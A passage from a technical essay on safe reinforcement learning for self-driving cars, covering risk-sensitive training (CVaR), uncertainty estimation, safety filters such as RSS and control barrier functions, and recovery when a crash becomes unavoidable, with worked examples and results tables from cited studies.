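*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) applied this idea to simulated driving with an actor-critic method. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) used CARLA to test a related policy that ranked actions by a single quantile. The policy improved almost every safety measure except the number of collisions with cars, though those collisions were about half as severe. *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) drew a new tail fraction at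 random for each training episode, so engineers can adjust the car's caution without retraining it.

Picking the action with the best CVaR at every step doesn't maximise the CVaR of the whole drive. Luo and Delage (2026) explain in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that the whole-drive problem can't be split into separate steps, and that the best policy may depend on how much reward the car has already collected.

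### How much more a rare crash counts

Suppose a crash costs $C$ and has a probability $p$ smaller than the tail fraction $q$, and nothing else costs anything. The worst drives then include all the crashes, which make up a share $p/q$ of them, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q=\frac{pC}{q}.$$

The expected cost is $pC$, so a tail fraction of 1% multiplies the weight of a one-in-a-million crash by only 100. It multiplies the score of every policy with rare crashes by the same factor. If crashes are the only cost, CVaR therefore ranks these policies exactly as the expected cost does.

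The factor does matter when crashes and progress share one return. In the worst case of the overtaking example, the penalty needed for a crash-free policy to score higher falls from about $2/p$ to about $2q/p$. For a one-in-a-million crash and $q = 0.01$, it falls from two million to 20,000. But the estimate is still just as noisy, because it depends on the same few crashes and dividing by $q$ magnifies their effect.

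Ordinary delays can also make up most of the tail. Suppose the cost of a drive is its delay in seconds, a crash counts as 1,000 seconds, and the worst 1% of drives lose an average of 60 seconds in traffic. Eliminating a crash that happens once in a million drives lowers the CVaR by about 0.1. Shortening those traffic delays by one second lowers it by 1, so training would favor a policy that saves that second over one that prevents the crashes. Keeping crash cost separate from delay avoids this, but then CVaR again ranks policies by expected cost.

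Training on only the worst one in a million episodes would give the crash its full weight, but the learner would still need millions of episodes to encounter such outcomes. Until it experiences a crash, it learns to avoid only the worst outcomes of ordinary driving, such as long queues.

Tail weighting has more effect shortly before a crash, when the crash has become more likely. If accelerating into a gap carries a 5% risk of a crash, training with a tail fraction of 5% scores that action as if a crash were certain. But a critic with few quantiles may miss the risk earlier on, when the crash is still unlikely. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest is at 1.6%, so a crash less likely than that barely affects even the lowest estimate.

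### Training on the worst episodes

CVaR can also be optimised without a distributional critic. The program drives $N$ episodes, finds the empirical quantile $\hat z_q$ of their returns, and adjusts the policy using only the episodes below it:

$$\hat\nabla=\frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i:\,R_i\le \hat z_q}(R_i-\hat z_q)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Training on only the worst 1% of 400 episodes uses at most four of them. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) also describe a problem they call blindness to success. In their maze, a shortcut passes a guard who sometimes demands a large payment, and a longer route avoids him. At one stage, up to half of the training episodes took the longer route. Training used only the worst 5% of episodes, and none of these took the longer route, so the learner never learned that it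 was better.

In most rounds, the worst episodes also had identical returns, so the factor $R_i-\hat z_q$ was zero for all of them and learning stopped. A fixed crash penalty could have the same effect on a policy early in training that crashes in most episodes, unless other reward terms make the returns differ between crashes.

Greenberg and colleagues also tested a driving game in which the car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. The leader makes 20 random choices per episode, each with a 0.2% chance of hard braking, so about 4% of episodes include it. Standard CVaR training with a 1% tail did worse than ordinary training, even when measured by CVaR.

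CeSoR learns which behaviour by the lead car produces low returns and simulates it more often, weighting the episodes to correct for the change. It also starts by training on all episodes and narrows to the worst 1% over the first 80% of training. CeSoR cut the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other two methods. The car kept a larger gap and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinary policy had. In the maze, both changes were needed. The method requires a simulator that can make the dangerous behaviour more common, so it relies partly on artificially generated dangerous situations.

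Luo and Delage propose a remedy that needs no such control. They add a quantile-based term that lets training use every episode. Their method learned cautious behaviour in maze, lunar lander and balancing tasks, but they did not test it on driving.

### Chance in traffic and the policy's own ignorance

A wide spread of returns can reflect real chance. At a junction with a blocked view, a car may or may not come out, and more training data will not remove that uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when a policy trained only on normal traffic encounters a speeding driver, and more data would reduce it. A distributional critic estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and in an unfamiliar scene its quantiles may be close together and wrong.

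Hoel and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on different random samples of the same experience. Each member's estimate is

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+b\,p_k(s,a),$$

where $f_k$ is a trained network, $p_k$ is a random network that never changes, and $b$ sets its influence. In familiar states, training teaches each $f_k$ to cancel its random partner, so the members agree. In unfamiliar states nothing has taught them to do so, and their estimates tend to scatter. If the variance between members, or the variance of the predicted returns, exceeds a threshold, the car switches to a simple backup policy.

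The networks in an ensemble can still agree on a wrong estimate. They all receive the same inputs, so if the perception system misses a motorcyclist, they all evaluate the road as if the motorcyclist weren't there. They also train in the same simulator, so if its drivers always give way, they will all predict outcomes as if real drivers did too. Agreement shows that training produced similar estimates, but not that those estimates are right.

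### Checking the predicted risks

Estimates of chance can also be wrong in familiar states. Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, tested 33 distributional agents on three simplified Atari games. From each state he checked, he restarted the game 2,000 times per action and compared the real returns with the predicted ones. He focused on states where the critic predicted that the two best actions differed in risk. The real returns contradicted 40–95% of the strongest such predictions, depending on the game and algorithm. In some states of Breakout, the ball was already lost and every future gave the same return, but the critic still predicted that one action was riskier than the other.

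Acting on these predictions helped in Breakout but did harm in Seaquest. Where the actions actually differed in risk, the most common type of distributional critic picked the safer one 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% for a policy based only on the mean. In Seaquest, the critic picked the safer action 34% of the time, compared with 63% for the mean-based policy. Training directly for CVaR did not fix the predictions. Averaging five networks reduced the share of predictions refuted from 95% to 57% in one game, but only from 100% to 98% in another.

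The same kind of critic was almost perfect in a test game that showed the size of each gamble on screen, so the architecture can represent real risk. Prasad did not test driving, where the risks of two actions may differ more than in these games. Most of the errors were false alarms, which in a car would mean braking for dangers that don't exist. The Seaquest result is more worrying because the risk-averse choice in that game was usually the riskier one.

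### A combined system at junctions

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, combined tail weighting, an ensemble and a safety filter in a system called RUDC. Five critics each estimate 32 quantiles, and the policy maximises their average CVaR over the worst 25% of returns. RUDC also adds up the two kinds of uncertainty within that tail:

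$$\sigma^2=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_n\bigl[\mathrm{CVaR}(Z_n)\bigr]}_{\text{disagreement between critics}}+\underbrace{\tfrac15\textstyle\sum_n\mathrm{Var}\bigl[Z_n\mid\text{worst }25\%\bigr]}_{\text{chance in traffic}}.$$

The filter changes actions that would bring the car too close to a vehicle or the road edge. It is looser when $\sigma$ is low and stricter when $\sigma$ is unusually high.

The researchers tested RUDC at simulated junctions without traffic lights, first with ordinary traffic and random destinations, then with left turns through traffic that was 50% denser. A violation is an episode that ends in a collision or a serious breach of the rules. The table shows two versions of RUDC and five of the comparison methods. SAC stands for soft actor-critic, and the unrolling safety layer adjusts each action to lower its predicted cost.

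| Method | Violations: ordinary / dense | Froze: ordinary / dense | Speed in m/s: ordinary / dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.1% / 35.3% | 3.5% / 3.3% | 8.5 / 8.7 |
| Distributional SAC | 14.6% / 21.6% | 4.6% / 7.1% | 8.3 / 7.7 |
| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 12.4% / 23.1% | 13.1% / 9.4% | 7.6 / 8.1 |
| Unrolling safety layer | 11.5% / 16.5% | 0.0% / 1.9% | 8.7 / 8.4 |
| Ensemble SAC, no filter | 15.2% / 28.5% | 5.9% / 4.5% | 7.9 / 8.1 |
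| RUDC, no filter | 10.1% / 15.5% | 0.1% / 1.2% | 7.8 / 7.5 |
| RUDC, full | 4.5% / 7.9% | 3.2% / 5.8% | 7.3 / 6.7 |

Comparing RUDC without its filter to the ensemble SAC, which also has no filter, is the best guide to the effect of tail weighting. With tail weighting, violations fell by a third in ordinary traffic and by nearly half in dense traffic. The size of the gain is uncertain because the ensemble's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost ten points in dense traffic. Adding the filter roughly halved the remaining violations.

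Full RUDC drove 14% slower than SAC in ordinary traffic and 23% slower in dense traffic. The filter accounted for nearly half of this slowdown and also made the car freeze more often. When Li and colleagues varied the tail fraction from 10% to 100%, smaller values generally reduced violations, but very small ones made the car treat normal traffic as dangerous and stop. They chose 25%, which gives a rare crash at most four times its usual weight. The system still had a violation in about one in 13 left turns in dense traffic.

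With a filter of fixed strictness, the car froze in 82–88% of episodes. RUDC's filter is looser than the fixed one about 95% of the time, so a looser fixed filter might also have ended most of the freezing. The experiment does not include one, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from using uncertainty.

In one unfamiliar scene, three crashed cars blocked the junction. The uncertainty estimate rose sharply, and the car braked and drove slowly around them. This is encouraging, but one scene cannot show how often the estimate would miss a danger.

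### Weighing harm and replaying dangerous events

A tail measure depends on the cost given to each outcome, and a flat crash cost ignores severity. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, multiply the probability of each possible collision by its estimated harm. The harm to road user $A$ rises with the collision's effective speed,

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}\,v_{\text{rel}},$$

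where $m$ is mass and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed of the two road users. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle at 10 metres per second, the effective speed is 9.4 for the cyclist and 0.6 for the car.

The cost combines the average risk to everyone, a penalty for spreading risk unequally, and the worst possible harm, however unlikely. A small probability does not shrink that last term, so it avoids the problem with $pC/q$. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the total cost near a limit. The reward is the one described earlier, which deducts only 10 points for hitting a vehicle, so much of the pressure to drive safely has to come from the separate cost.

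The cost was close to zero at most steps, with occasional spikes, so uniform replay rarely showed the learner a dangerous moment. Like DSAC-H, Li and Okhrin's method more often replays steps where the critics' predictions were most wrong. A step's priority is

$$w_r|\delta_r|+w_c|\delta_c|,$$

where $\delta_r$ and $\delta_c$ are the errors in predicted reward and cost, and the larger error gets the larger weight. If the reward error is 1 and the cost error is 4, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8 and the priority is 3.4. A routine step with errors of 0.1 has a priority of 0.1. The method therefore replays surprising dangers more often, and a danger that the critic already predicts well gets no extra attention.

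Training used 1,300 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo, and testing used 75 others. At the strictest cost limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 with this replay and 0.165 without it, compared with 0.398 for a policy with no ethical cost. The replay also reduced the risk at the two looser limits. But in a version that counted only the ego vehicle's own risk, it increased the risk to others at one of the three limits.

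These figures are estimated risks, and the cost function used in training relied on the same estimates, so they are weaker evidence than a fall in actual crashes would be. In one test scene, the full system stayed behind a cyclist, while the policy without an ethical cost tried to squeeze past despite oncoming traffic. Waiting was sensible there, but it shows that reducing risk can slow the car's progress.

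The risk estimate can also miss rare acts, because it sets the collision probability to zero whenever the most likely paths of the two road users don't overlap. A cyclist who will probably ride straight past the car but might swerve into it therefore adds nothing to the average risk.

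## Can a separate safety filter block dangerous actions?

Cost limits, tail weighting and better replay change what the policy learns, but a neural network still makes the final choice of action. A safety filter is a component outside the learned policy that can overrule that choice, by checking each proposed action and blocking or changing the unsafe ones. Waymo's validation layer does this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues arrived at a related design in 2016 from their argument that if no crash penalty works, safety has to come from outside the average reward.

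### Learning the desires and planning the trajectory

Their design splits driving into two steps. A learned policy maps the situation to a set of "Desires", and a planner with no learned components turns the Desires into a trajectory. In their merging manoeuvre, the Desires are a target speed, a position across the road (a lane centre or a lane marking) and a label for every other vehicle. The label determines whether the car gives way to that vehicle, goes first, or keeps clear of its path.

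The planner scores each candidate trajectory by how far it departs from the Desires. Suppose the policy has labelled a car "give way" and the two paths cross. If the ego vehicle would reach the crossing point at time $t_{\text{ego}}$ and the other car at $t_{\text{other}}$, the trajectory has a cost of

$$\max(0,\; t_{\text{other}} - t_{\text{ego}} + 0.5).$$

Arriving 0.2 seconds after the other car adds a penalty of 0.3, and arriving at least half a second after it adds none. The planner can trade this penalty against others, such as the one for driving too slowly. Under the hard constraints, however, it rejects any trajectory that leaves the roadway or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same moment, however well the trajectory fits the Desires.

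This also makes learning easier. If the planner prevents every crash, each return lies between −1 and 1, so the variance is at most 1, compared with about $10^8$ in the earlier example with a penalty of $10^7$. The policy can then learn how to negotiate a merge from a manageable number of episodes.

The 2016 paper contains no crash rates to support the design. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present its experiment, which used proprietary software, as a demonstration. The planner's trajectories also cover only one second, in ten points spaced 0.1 seconds apart. The cars in the scenario drive at about 16 metres per second and would need two seconds to stop, even with very hard braking of 8 m/s². A trajectory could therefore satisfy the constraints for the full second and still leave the car unable to avoid a crash just afterwards.

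### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

A filter therefore has to check that a safe action will still be available after the one it allows. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) includes this requirement in its definition of a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the filter can verify that action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one action that would also pass. A car that starts in such a state will always have a safe action available until the end of the episode. The function may reject safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one, so some excess caution is built in.

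The survey sorts filters by what they do with an unsafe action. Suppose a self-driving car is closing on a slower car, and its policy assigns probability 0.5 to accelerating, 0.3 to holding its speed and 0.2 to braking. Only accelerating fails the filter's safety check.

- **Replacement** waits for the policy to choose. If it chooses to accelerate, the filter substitutes a verified action, either a random one or a fixed emergency manoeuvre such as hard braking.
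- **Projection** substitutes the verified action closest to the one the policy chose. If the policy requests an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the highest safe value is 0.5, the car accelerates at 0.5.
- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses and rescales the rest. The car now holds its speed with probability 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.4.

In symbols, the masked policy is

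$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}.$$

Masking a short list of manoeuvres is easy because the filter can check each one. With continuous steering and acceleration, the filter has to compute a region of safe actions at every step. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there is no obvious distance between "change lane" and "brake". Replacement can work with a single known safe action, so it is the only practical choice when there is no time to compute more.

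Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms. All three kept the system safe during and after training. Replacement, the simplest, performed best on average. These tasks have known physics and no other road users, so the ranking may not hold in traffic. The harder problem on a road is writing a trustworthy safety function.

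### A rule for following distance

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas and logical rules that define safe driving. The best-known formula gives the gap a car must keep from the one ahead. It assumes a bad case: the lead car brakes as hard as it can, while the follower accelerates throughout its response time and only then starts to brake. The minimum gap is

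$$d = v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v$ and $v_{\text{lead}}$ are the two speeds, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the follower's highest acceleration during that time, $b$ is the braking it will apply afterwards, and $b_{\text{lead}}$ is the hardest braking expected of the lead car.

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 15.25 metres before it brakes and reaches 31 metres per second. It then needs 120.1 metres to stop, while the lead car needs 56.3. The minimum gap is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. If the follower brakes at 6 m/s² instead, its stopping distance falls to 80.1 metres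 and the gap to about 39 metres.

Changing one assumption has halved the gap. At this speed, 79 metres is 2.6 seconds of driving. In busy traffic, other cars will often move into a space that large, and the ego vehicle will have to drop back each time. But a gap of 39 metres is safe only if the ego vehicle can brake at 6 m/s². If a wet road limits it to 4 m/s² and the lead car makes an emergency stop, the ego vehicle will hit the lead car at about 18 metres per second (64 km/h), even though the filter approved the gap until the lead car braked.

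### Barriers and reachable sets

A rule based on a minimum gap can leave the car alone until it crosses the line and then brake hard. A control barrier function acts earlier and more gradually. It is a number $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, and the filter requires

$$\dot h + \kappa h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Well inside the safe region $h$ may fall quickly. The closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all.

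Nageshrao, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Robust AI Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a filter of this kind from the carmaker Ford. For a vehicle ahead, $h$ is the gap minus 6 metres and minus the distance the ego vehicle covers in one second. If the ego vehicle drives at 30 metres per second and the car ahead at a steady 25, the gap shrinks by 5 metres per second. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the condition becomes

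$$\text{acceleration} \le 0.5h - 5.$$

At a gap of 60 metres, $h$ is 24 and the acceleration limit is 7 m/s², which rules out nothing in practice. At 46 metres, $h$ is 10 and the car may no longer accelerate. At 40 metres, $h$ is 4 and the car must brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the policy's chosen action there is to hold speed, projection changes it to braking at exactly 3 m/s².

The Ford filter has similar functions for vehicles to the side and for the edges of the road, so it can also correct the steering. Near an obstacle, it chooses between braking and steering by comparing the distance each needs. Braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed, while the distance needed for steering grows in proportion to it, so steering needs less distance at high closing speeds.

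The protection a barrier function gives is limited by the formula for $h$. At 30 metres per second, the Ford boundary lies at a gap of 36 metres, which is less than either of the RSS distances above, because $h$ doesn't allow for the car ahead making an emergency stop. Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that a suitable function is hard to find when obstacles move.

The most cautious approach is to compute a reachable set, which contains every position another vehicle could occupy at each future moment. Suppose a car is 40 metres from a junction and approaching at 10 m/s. It would arrive in four seconds at a steady speed, but a filter that assumes only that the car cannot accelerate at more than 8 m/s² must allow for it arriving in 2.2 seconds. A self-driving car that needs three seconds to clear the junction must then wait, although almost any real driver would have left it enough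 time.

### A filter that never caused a collision but rarely arrived

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff used reachable sets to mask the actions of a PPO policy. They trained and tested it on recorded traffic at three junctions in Aachen, Germany. In each of almost 5,000 scenarios, they removed one vehicle and gave the policy that vehicle's starting point and destination. The policy chose among 63 combinations of lane, turning direction and acceleration, plus a fail-safe manoeuvre.

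The filter makes two checks. The lane check requires a safe distance from vehicles in the current lane and, for a lane change, in the new one. The junction check keeps the car out of any part of the junction that another vehicle could have reached by then. Every plan must end with an emergency manoeuvre, either braking to a standstill or accelerating out of the junction and then stopping, and this manoeuvre must also pass the checks. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its destination, followed by the share in which it caused a collision.

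| Filter | First crossroads | Second crossroads | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
| Lane check only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Junction check only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Both checks | 29.9% / 0% | 25.3% / 0% | 28.8% / 0% |

With both checks, the car caused no collisions but reached its destination in only 25–30% of scenarios. The researchers attribute this mainly to the cautious settings that the guarantee requires. The lane check alone gave a better balance at the two crossroads, where the car crashed less and arrived more often than with no filter. At the T-junction, it crashed slightly more and arrived slightly less often than with no filter.

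The zero-collision result also depends on what the experiment left out. The filter received the exact position and speed of every vehicle, with nothing hidden from view, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists. The researchers removed scenarios that began in an unsafe state, and some in which a vehicle appeared close by just after the start. They also dropped a fourth junction because the car mostly stood still there. Their figures exclude collisions caused by other vehicles, such as those that hit the self-driving car from behind. This is reasonable because the traffic was recorded, so the other drivers could not react to the car, but it means the test cannot show whether such a hesitant car would provoke rear-end crashes.

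### Less cautious filters at junctions

Isele and colleagues used each vehicle's probable path to decide which actions to mask. They assumed that other cars keep their speed, then surrounded each predicted position with a margin that grows with time and is meant to cover six standard deviations of the prediction error. The filter blocks any action that would make the ego vehicle's path overlap one of these regions. The policy, a DQN, could wait or go with one of three accelerations.

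No collisions occurred in 20,000 simulated training episodes. Learning still helped within the filter's limits. The policy trained to keep its distance often waited a little longer than the filter required when traffic was sparse, and took the first permitted gap when it was dense. A rule with a fixed margin did much worse. However, the 20-second time limit started only once the filter had found a safe action, so the results exclude any waiting before that.

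Isele and colleagues also derive a guarantee, which is much weaker than a proof that crashes are impossible. If $k$ is the safety margin in standard deviations of another car's random movement, the probability that the car leaves the margin is at most

$$\frac{1}{2k^2}.$$

In their example, the margin is 15 metres, the random movement has a standard deviation of 3 metres, and the other driver is assumed to take up to 8 metres of evasive action. The effective margin is then 23 metres, or 7.7 standard deviations, and the bound on the risk is 0.85% per vehicle. If the driver moved 8 metres the wrong way instead, the margin would be 7 metres and the bound would be 9%. The true risk is probably far lower, because the formula allows for almost any distribution of errors. But guaranteeing a risk of one in a million with this formula would require a margin of about 2 kilometres.

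In *Safe and Rule-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, Zhang, Kacem and colleagues used RSS as the filter at a simulated crossroads where drivers give way to the right. If RSS classed the situation as dangerous and the policy did not brake, the filter braked instead. They also tried a penalty of 0.1 for every step on which the policy failed to brake in a dangerous situation. They tested each version on 2,000 episodes.

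| Version | Arrived | Collided | Broke the priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 88.6% | 10.9% | 33.3% |
| DQN with a reward for giving way | 97.1% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| Same, with danger penalty | 88.2% | 11.7% | 28.2% |
| Same, with braking filter | 96.4% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Same, with both | 98.6% | 0% | 2.6% |

The penalty on its own made the policy worse. When the car had already crossed the stop line and another vehicle was coming, driving on ended the penalties sooner than waiting did, so the policy learned to drive on. Once the filter blocked that option, the same penalty helped.

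This car arrived far more often than the one in Aachen, but its task was easier. It never drove faster than 18 km/h, all the other vehicles obeyed the priority rule, and there was only one junction. Zero collisions in 2,000 episodes is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about one in 670. That is encouraging for a research system, but human drivers crash far less often than that.

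### Filters on simulated highways

*Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* uses two safety cages, which are among the simplest filters. One sets a minimum level of braking based on the time gap to the car ahead, and the other sets one based on the time to collision. The car applies the highest of these two minimums and the policy's own braking. If it is travelling at 30 metres per second, 36 metres behind a car travelling at 20, the time gap is 1.2 seconds and the first cage requires 40% of full braking. The time to collision is 3.6 seconds, so the second cage does not yet require any. During 5,000 training episodes, the policy without cages crashed 30 times, while the policy with them never crashed. The road had a single lane and one other vehicle, so braking was always a sensible response.

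Before it adopted barrier functions, the Ford group used a hand-written filter on a simulated three-lane highway. The filter checked the gap to nearby vehicles, replaced unsafe actions with braking, and prevented or aborted unsafe lane changes. Nageshrao and colleagues report that without the filter, a standard DQN never learned to drive acceptably and always ended up crashing. The group switched to barrier functions because engineers write such rules with particular collisions in mind, and other drivers do things the engineers did not imagine.

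Model predictive control can enforce constraints while it plans. It computes the best trajectory for the next few seconds, carries out the first step and then plans again. To do this fast enough, many systems simplify the problem around the previous solution, so they find only the best trajectory close to the old one. If the old trajectory stays behind a lorry, the planner may never find one that overtakes it. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023), a learned policy proposes a new starting trajectory, which the planner then refines.

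They ran 1,000 episodes of each method on a three-lane highway. In light traffic, the car collided or left the road in 62.5% of episodes with the planner alone, 30.8% with the learned policy and 21.5% with the combination. In dense traffic, it did so in 78.8%, 54.0% and 35.3%. The combination was the safest in both conditions, but it still failed in more than a fifth of episodes, even though the other cars never changed lanes. This may be partly because its collision constraints are not strict. If no trajectory satisfies them, the planner can break them for a large penalty. This ensures that it always returns an answer, but it also means that a planner with constraints is not necessarily a safety filter.

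### Does the policy come to rely on the filter?

If a filter corrects every mistake during training, the policy may never learn to avoid them. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate towards a stationary car and the filter brakes instead. The episode continues and the policy keeps receiving rewards. If the algorithm credits those rewards to the proposed action, the policy learns to accelerate in that situation. If the filter then failed, this policy could be more dangerous than one trained without a filter.

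Masking creates a similar gap, because the policy never takes the forbidden actions during training. A DQN therefore doesn't learn that they are bad, and its value estimates for them are untested.

Two common remedies are to credit the reward to the action the car carried out, or to subtract a penalty whenever the filter steps in. In the pendulum and quadrotor benchmark, adding a penalty improved performance. The most direct test of reliance is the highway study, in which policies trained with safety cages and a small penalty still drove without crashing once the cages were off. The small network came close to crashing, with a time gap that once fell to 0.79 seconds. Policies can therefore avoid relying on the filter, at least in a task as simple as following one car.

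On Ford's highway, the policy still needed its filter after training. Nageshrao and colleagues let it keep learning from the filter's interventions for another 30,000 episodes, and the interventions became less frequent but never stopped. The researchers suggest that the network still made occasional errors and that the filter's rigid rules blocked some harmless actions. These explanations give reason both to keep the filter on the road and to improve it.

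### What the guarantees assume

A proof of safety applies to a model of the road. Krasowski and colleagues state in their survey that the model must cover everything relevant to safety, including the largest possible errors in measurement and prediction. Without such a model, safety cannot be proved.

The filter's assumption that perception is accurate is the one most likely to fail without warning. A filter that uses the same perception system as the policy will miss the same objects, much as the networks in an ensemble can share the same errors. It will approve a turn across the path of a motorcyclist that the system has missed. The filter's assumptions about vehicle dynamics can fail in a similar way, as in the wet road example.

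Assumptions about other drivers are hard to get right. If they are too optimistic, the filter will approve actions that a reckless driver can turn into a crash, and if they are too pessimistic, the car freezes, as it did in Aachen. Designers often settle for a weaker guarantee that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision. Crashes that somebody else causes and that the car could not have avoided don't violate this guarantee. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it protects passengers less than it may seem to, because other people commit many of the rare acts that make driving dangerous.

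When an assumption fails, the car can also end up in a state where no action passes the check. The guarantee is that a car starting from a safe state never reaches such a state, so it doesn't cover what happens if the car does. The Aachen system falls back on the last emergency manoeuvre it verified, and Ford's barrier filter brakes as hard as it can when it finds no steering solution.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) argue that fixed rules such as RSS cannot prevent undesirable situations when other road users behave unexpectedly. They trained a second network to predict the next few states of traffic, and penalised the policy during training if any predicted state broke a safety rule. In 3,000 test episodes, the policy trained with these predictions had significantly fewer collisions than one that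 had only a hand-written rule, but it still had some. The experiment is weak evidence against RSS itself, because they tested a simpler rule based on the gap and closing speed between vehicles. The prediction network also learned from past driving, so it has the same difficulty with events missing from its data.

Defenders of filters reply that explicit assumptions are an advantage. The safety cages consist of a few lines of arithmetic, and their designers point out that engineers can verify such rules by traditional methods, which they cannot do with a neural network. Engineers cannot look up the braking rate implicit in a policy network, but they can check the one in a rule by measuring how hard the car brakes on a wet road, or by counting how often real drivers brake at more than 8 m/s². If drivers brake that hard too often, engineers can change the braking rate assumed in the rule and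 calculate the effect on the following distance.

This reply is persuasive for assumptions that are written down and measurable. It is less persuasive for perception, where the important failures are rare and hard to sample. Stating the assumptions also makes the trade-off between caution and progress visible but doesn't remove it. The Aachen researchers propose to reduce freezing by adding traffic rules to the filter's predictions, so that it no longer has to allow for every physically possible movement. The car could then enter a junction when the other driver must stop, but the guarantee would no longer cover a driver who doesn't.

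## What can the car do once it is already in danger?

When a safety filter's assumptions fail, the car may reach a state where no action passes the filter's check. It then has to recover, or at least crash less severely. The training methods covered so far give it little practice at either.

### Why preventing crashes does not teach recovery

Training episodes usually end when the car crashes, and a policy that drives well rarely comes close to crashing. A filter that hides the policy's errors can also keep it from learning robust behaviour, as Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of how self-driving cars prepare for emergencies.

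In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested how current end-to-end models react to sudden danger. They edited recorded street scenes to put a pedestrian or a stationary car in the ego vehicle's path, 0.5 to 2 seconds ahead, and compared the trajectories that six models planned with and without the object. Four models barely reacted, and when they failed to avoid a collision, they reduced the impact speed by less than 2 km/h on average. The other two, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, did better, but even in the most favourable case 62% of the plans were unsafe.

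Reinforcement learning did not help a model called ReCogDrive respond to a stationary car. The researchers compared versions from successive stages of training, with the car two seconds ahead and speeds below 20 km/h. After imitation learning, showing the model the car raised the share of safe plans by 4.9 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, it raised the share by only 3.3 points, although the model's score on an ordinary driving benchmark had risen from 86.5 to 90.8.

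The reason is that the training method, like NVIDIA's, can only reinforce trajectories that the model already produces. Theodoridis and colleagues sampled 32 trajectories from the imitation-trained model in each of 300 dangerous scenes. The method would have reinforced a safe trajectory in only 1.3% of the scenes, because the model almost never produced trajectories that braked hard enough.

### When a crash can no longer be avoided

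In an inevitable collision state, every trajectory open to the car ends in a crash. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) credits the concept to the roboticists Fraichard and Asama. Whether a collision is inevitable depends on what other road users do next, which the car can only predict. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) finds the moment a crash became unavoidable by searching for an evasive path within the limits of tyre grip while the other vehicles move as recorded. This is useful for analysing a crash afterwards, but a car can't do the same while driving because it doesn't know how the other vehicles will move.

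Cars also cannot rule out entering these states. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a driver who approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. Until the lane change, the approach looks just like the start of a rear-end collision. A car designed to guarantee safety would have to take evasive action against many such manoeuvres every day.

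Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), and there is no room to swerve. The car takes 0.2 seconds to respond and covers 3 metres in that time. It then has 12 metres in which to brake at 8 m/s², so its speed at impact is

$$v=\sqrt{15^2-2\times 8\times 12}=\sqrt{33}\approx 5.7\ \text{m/s}.$$

Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the car hits the pedestrian with 33/225, or about 15%, of its original energy. Each further tenth of a second of delay adds about 11 percentage points.

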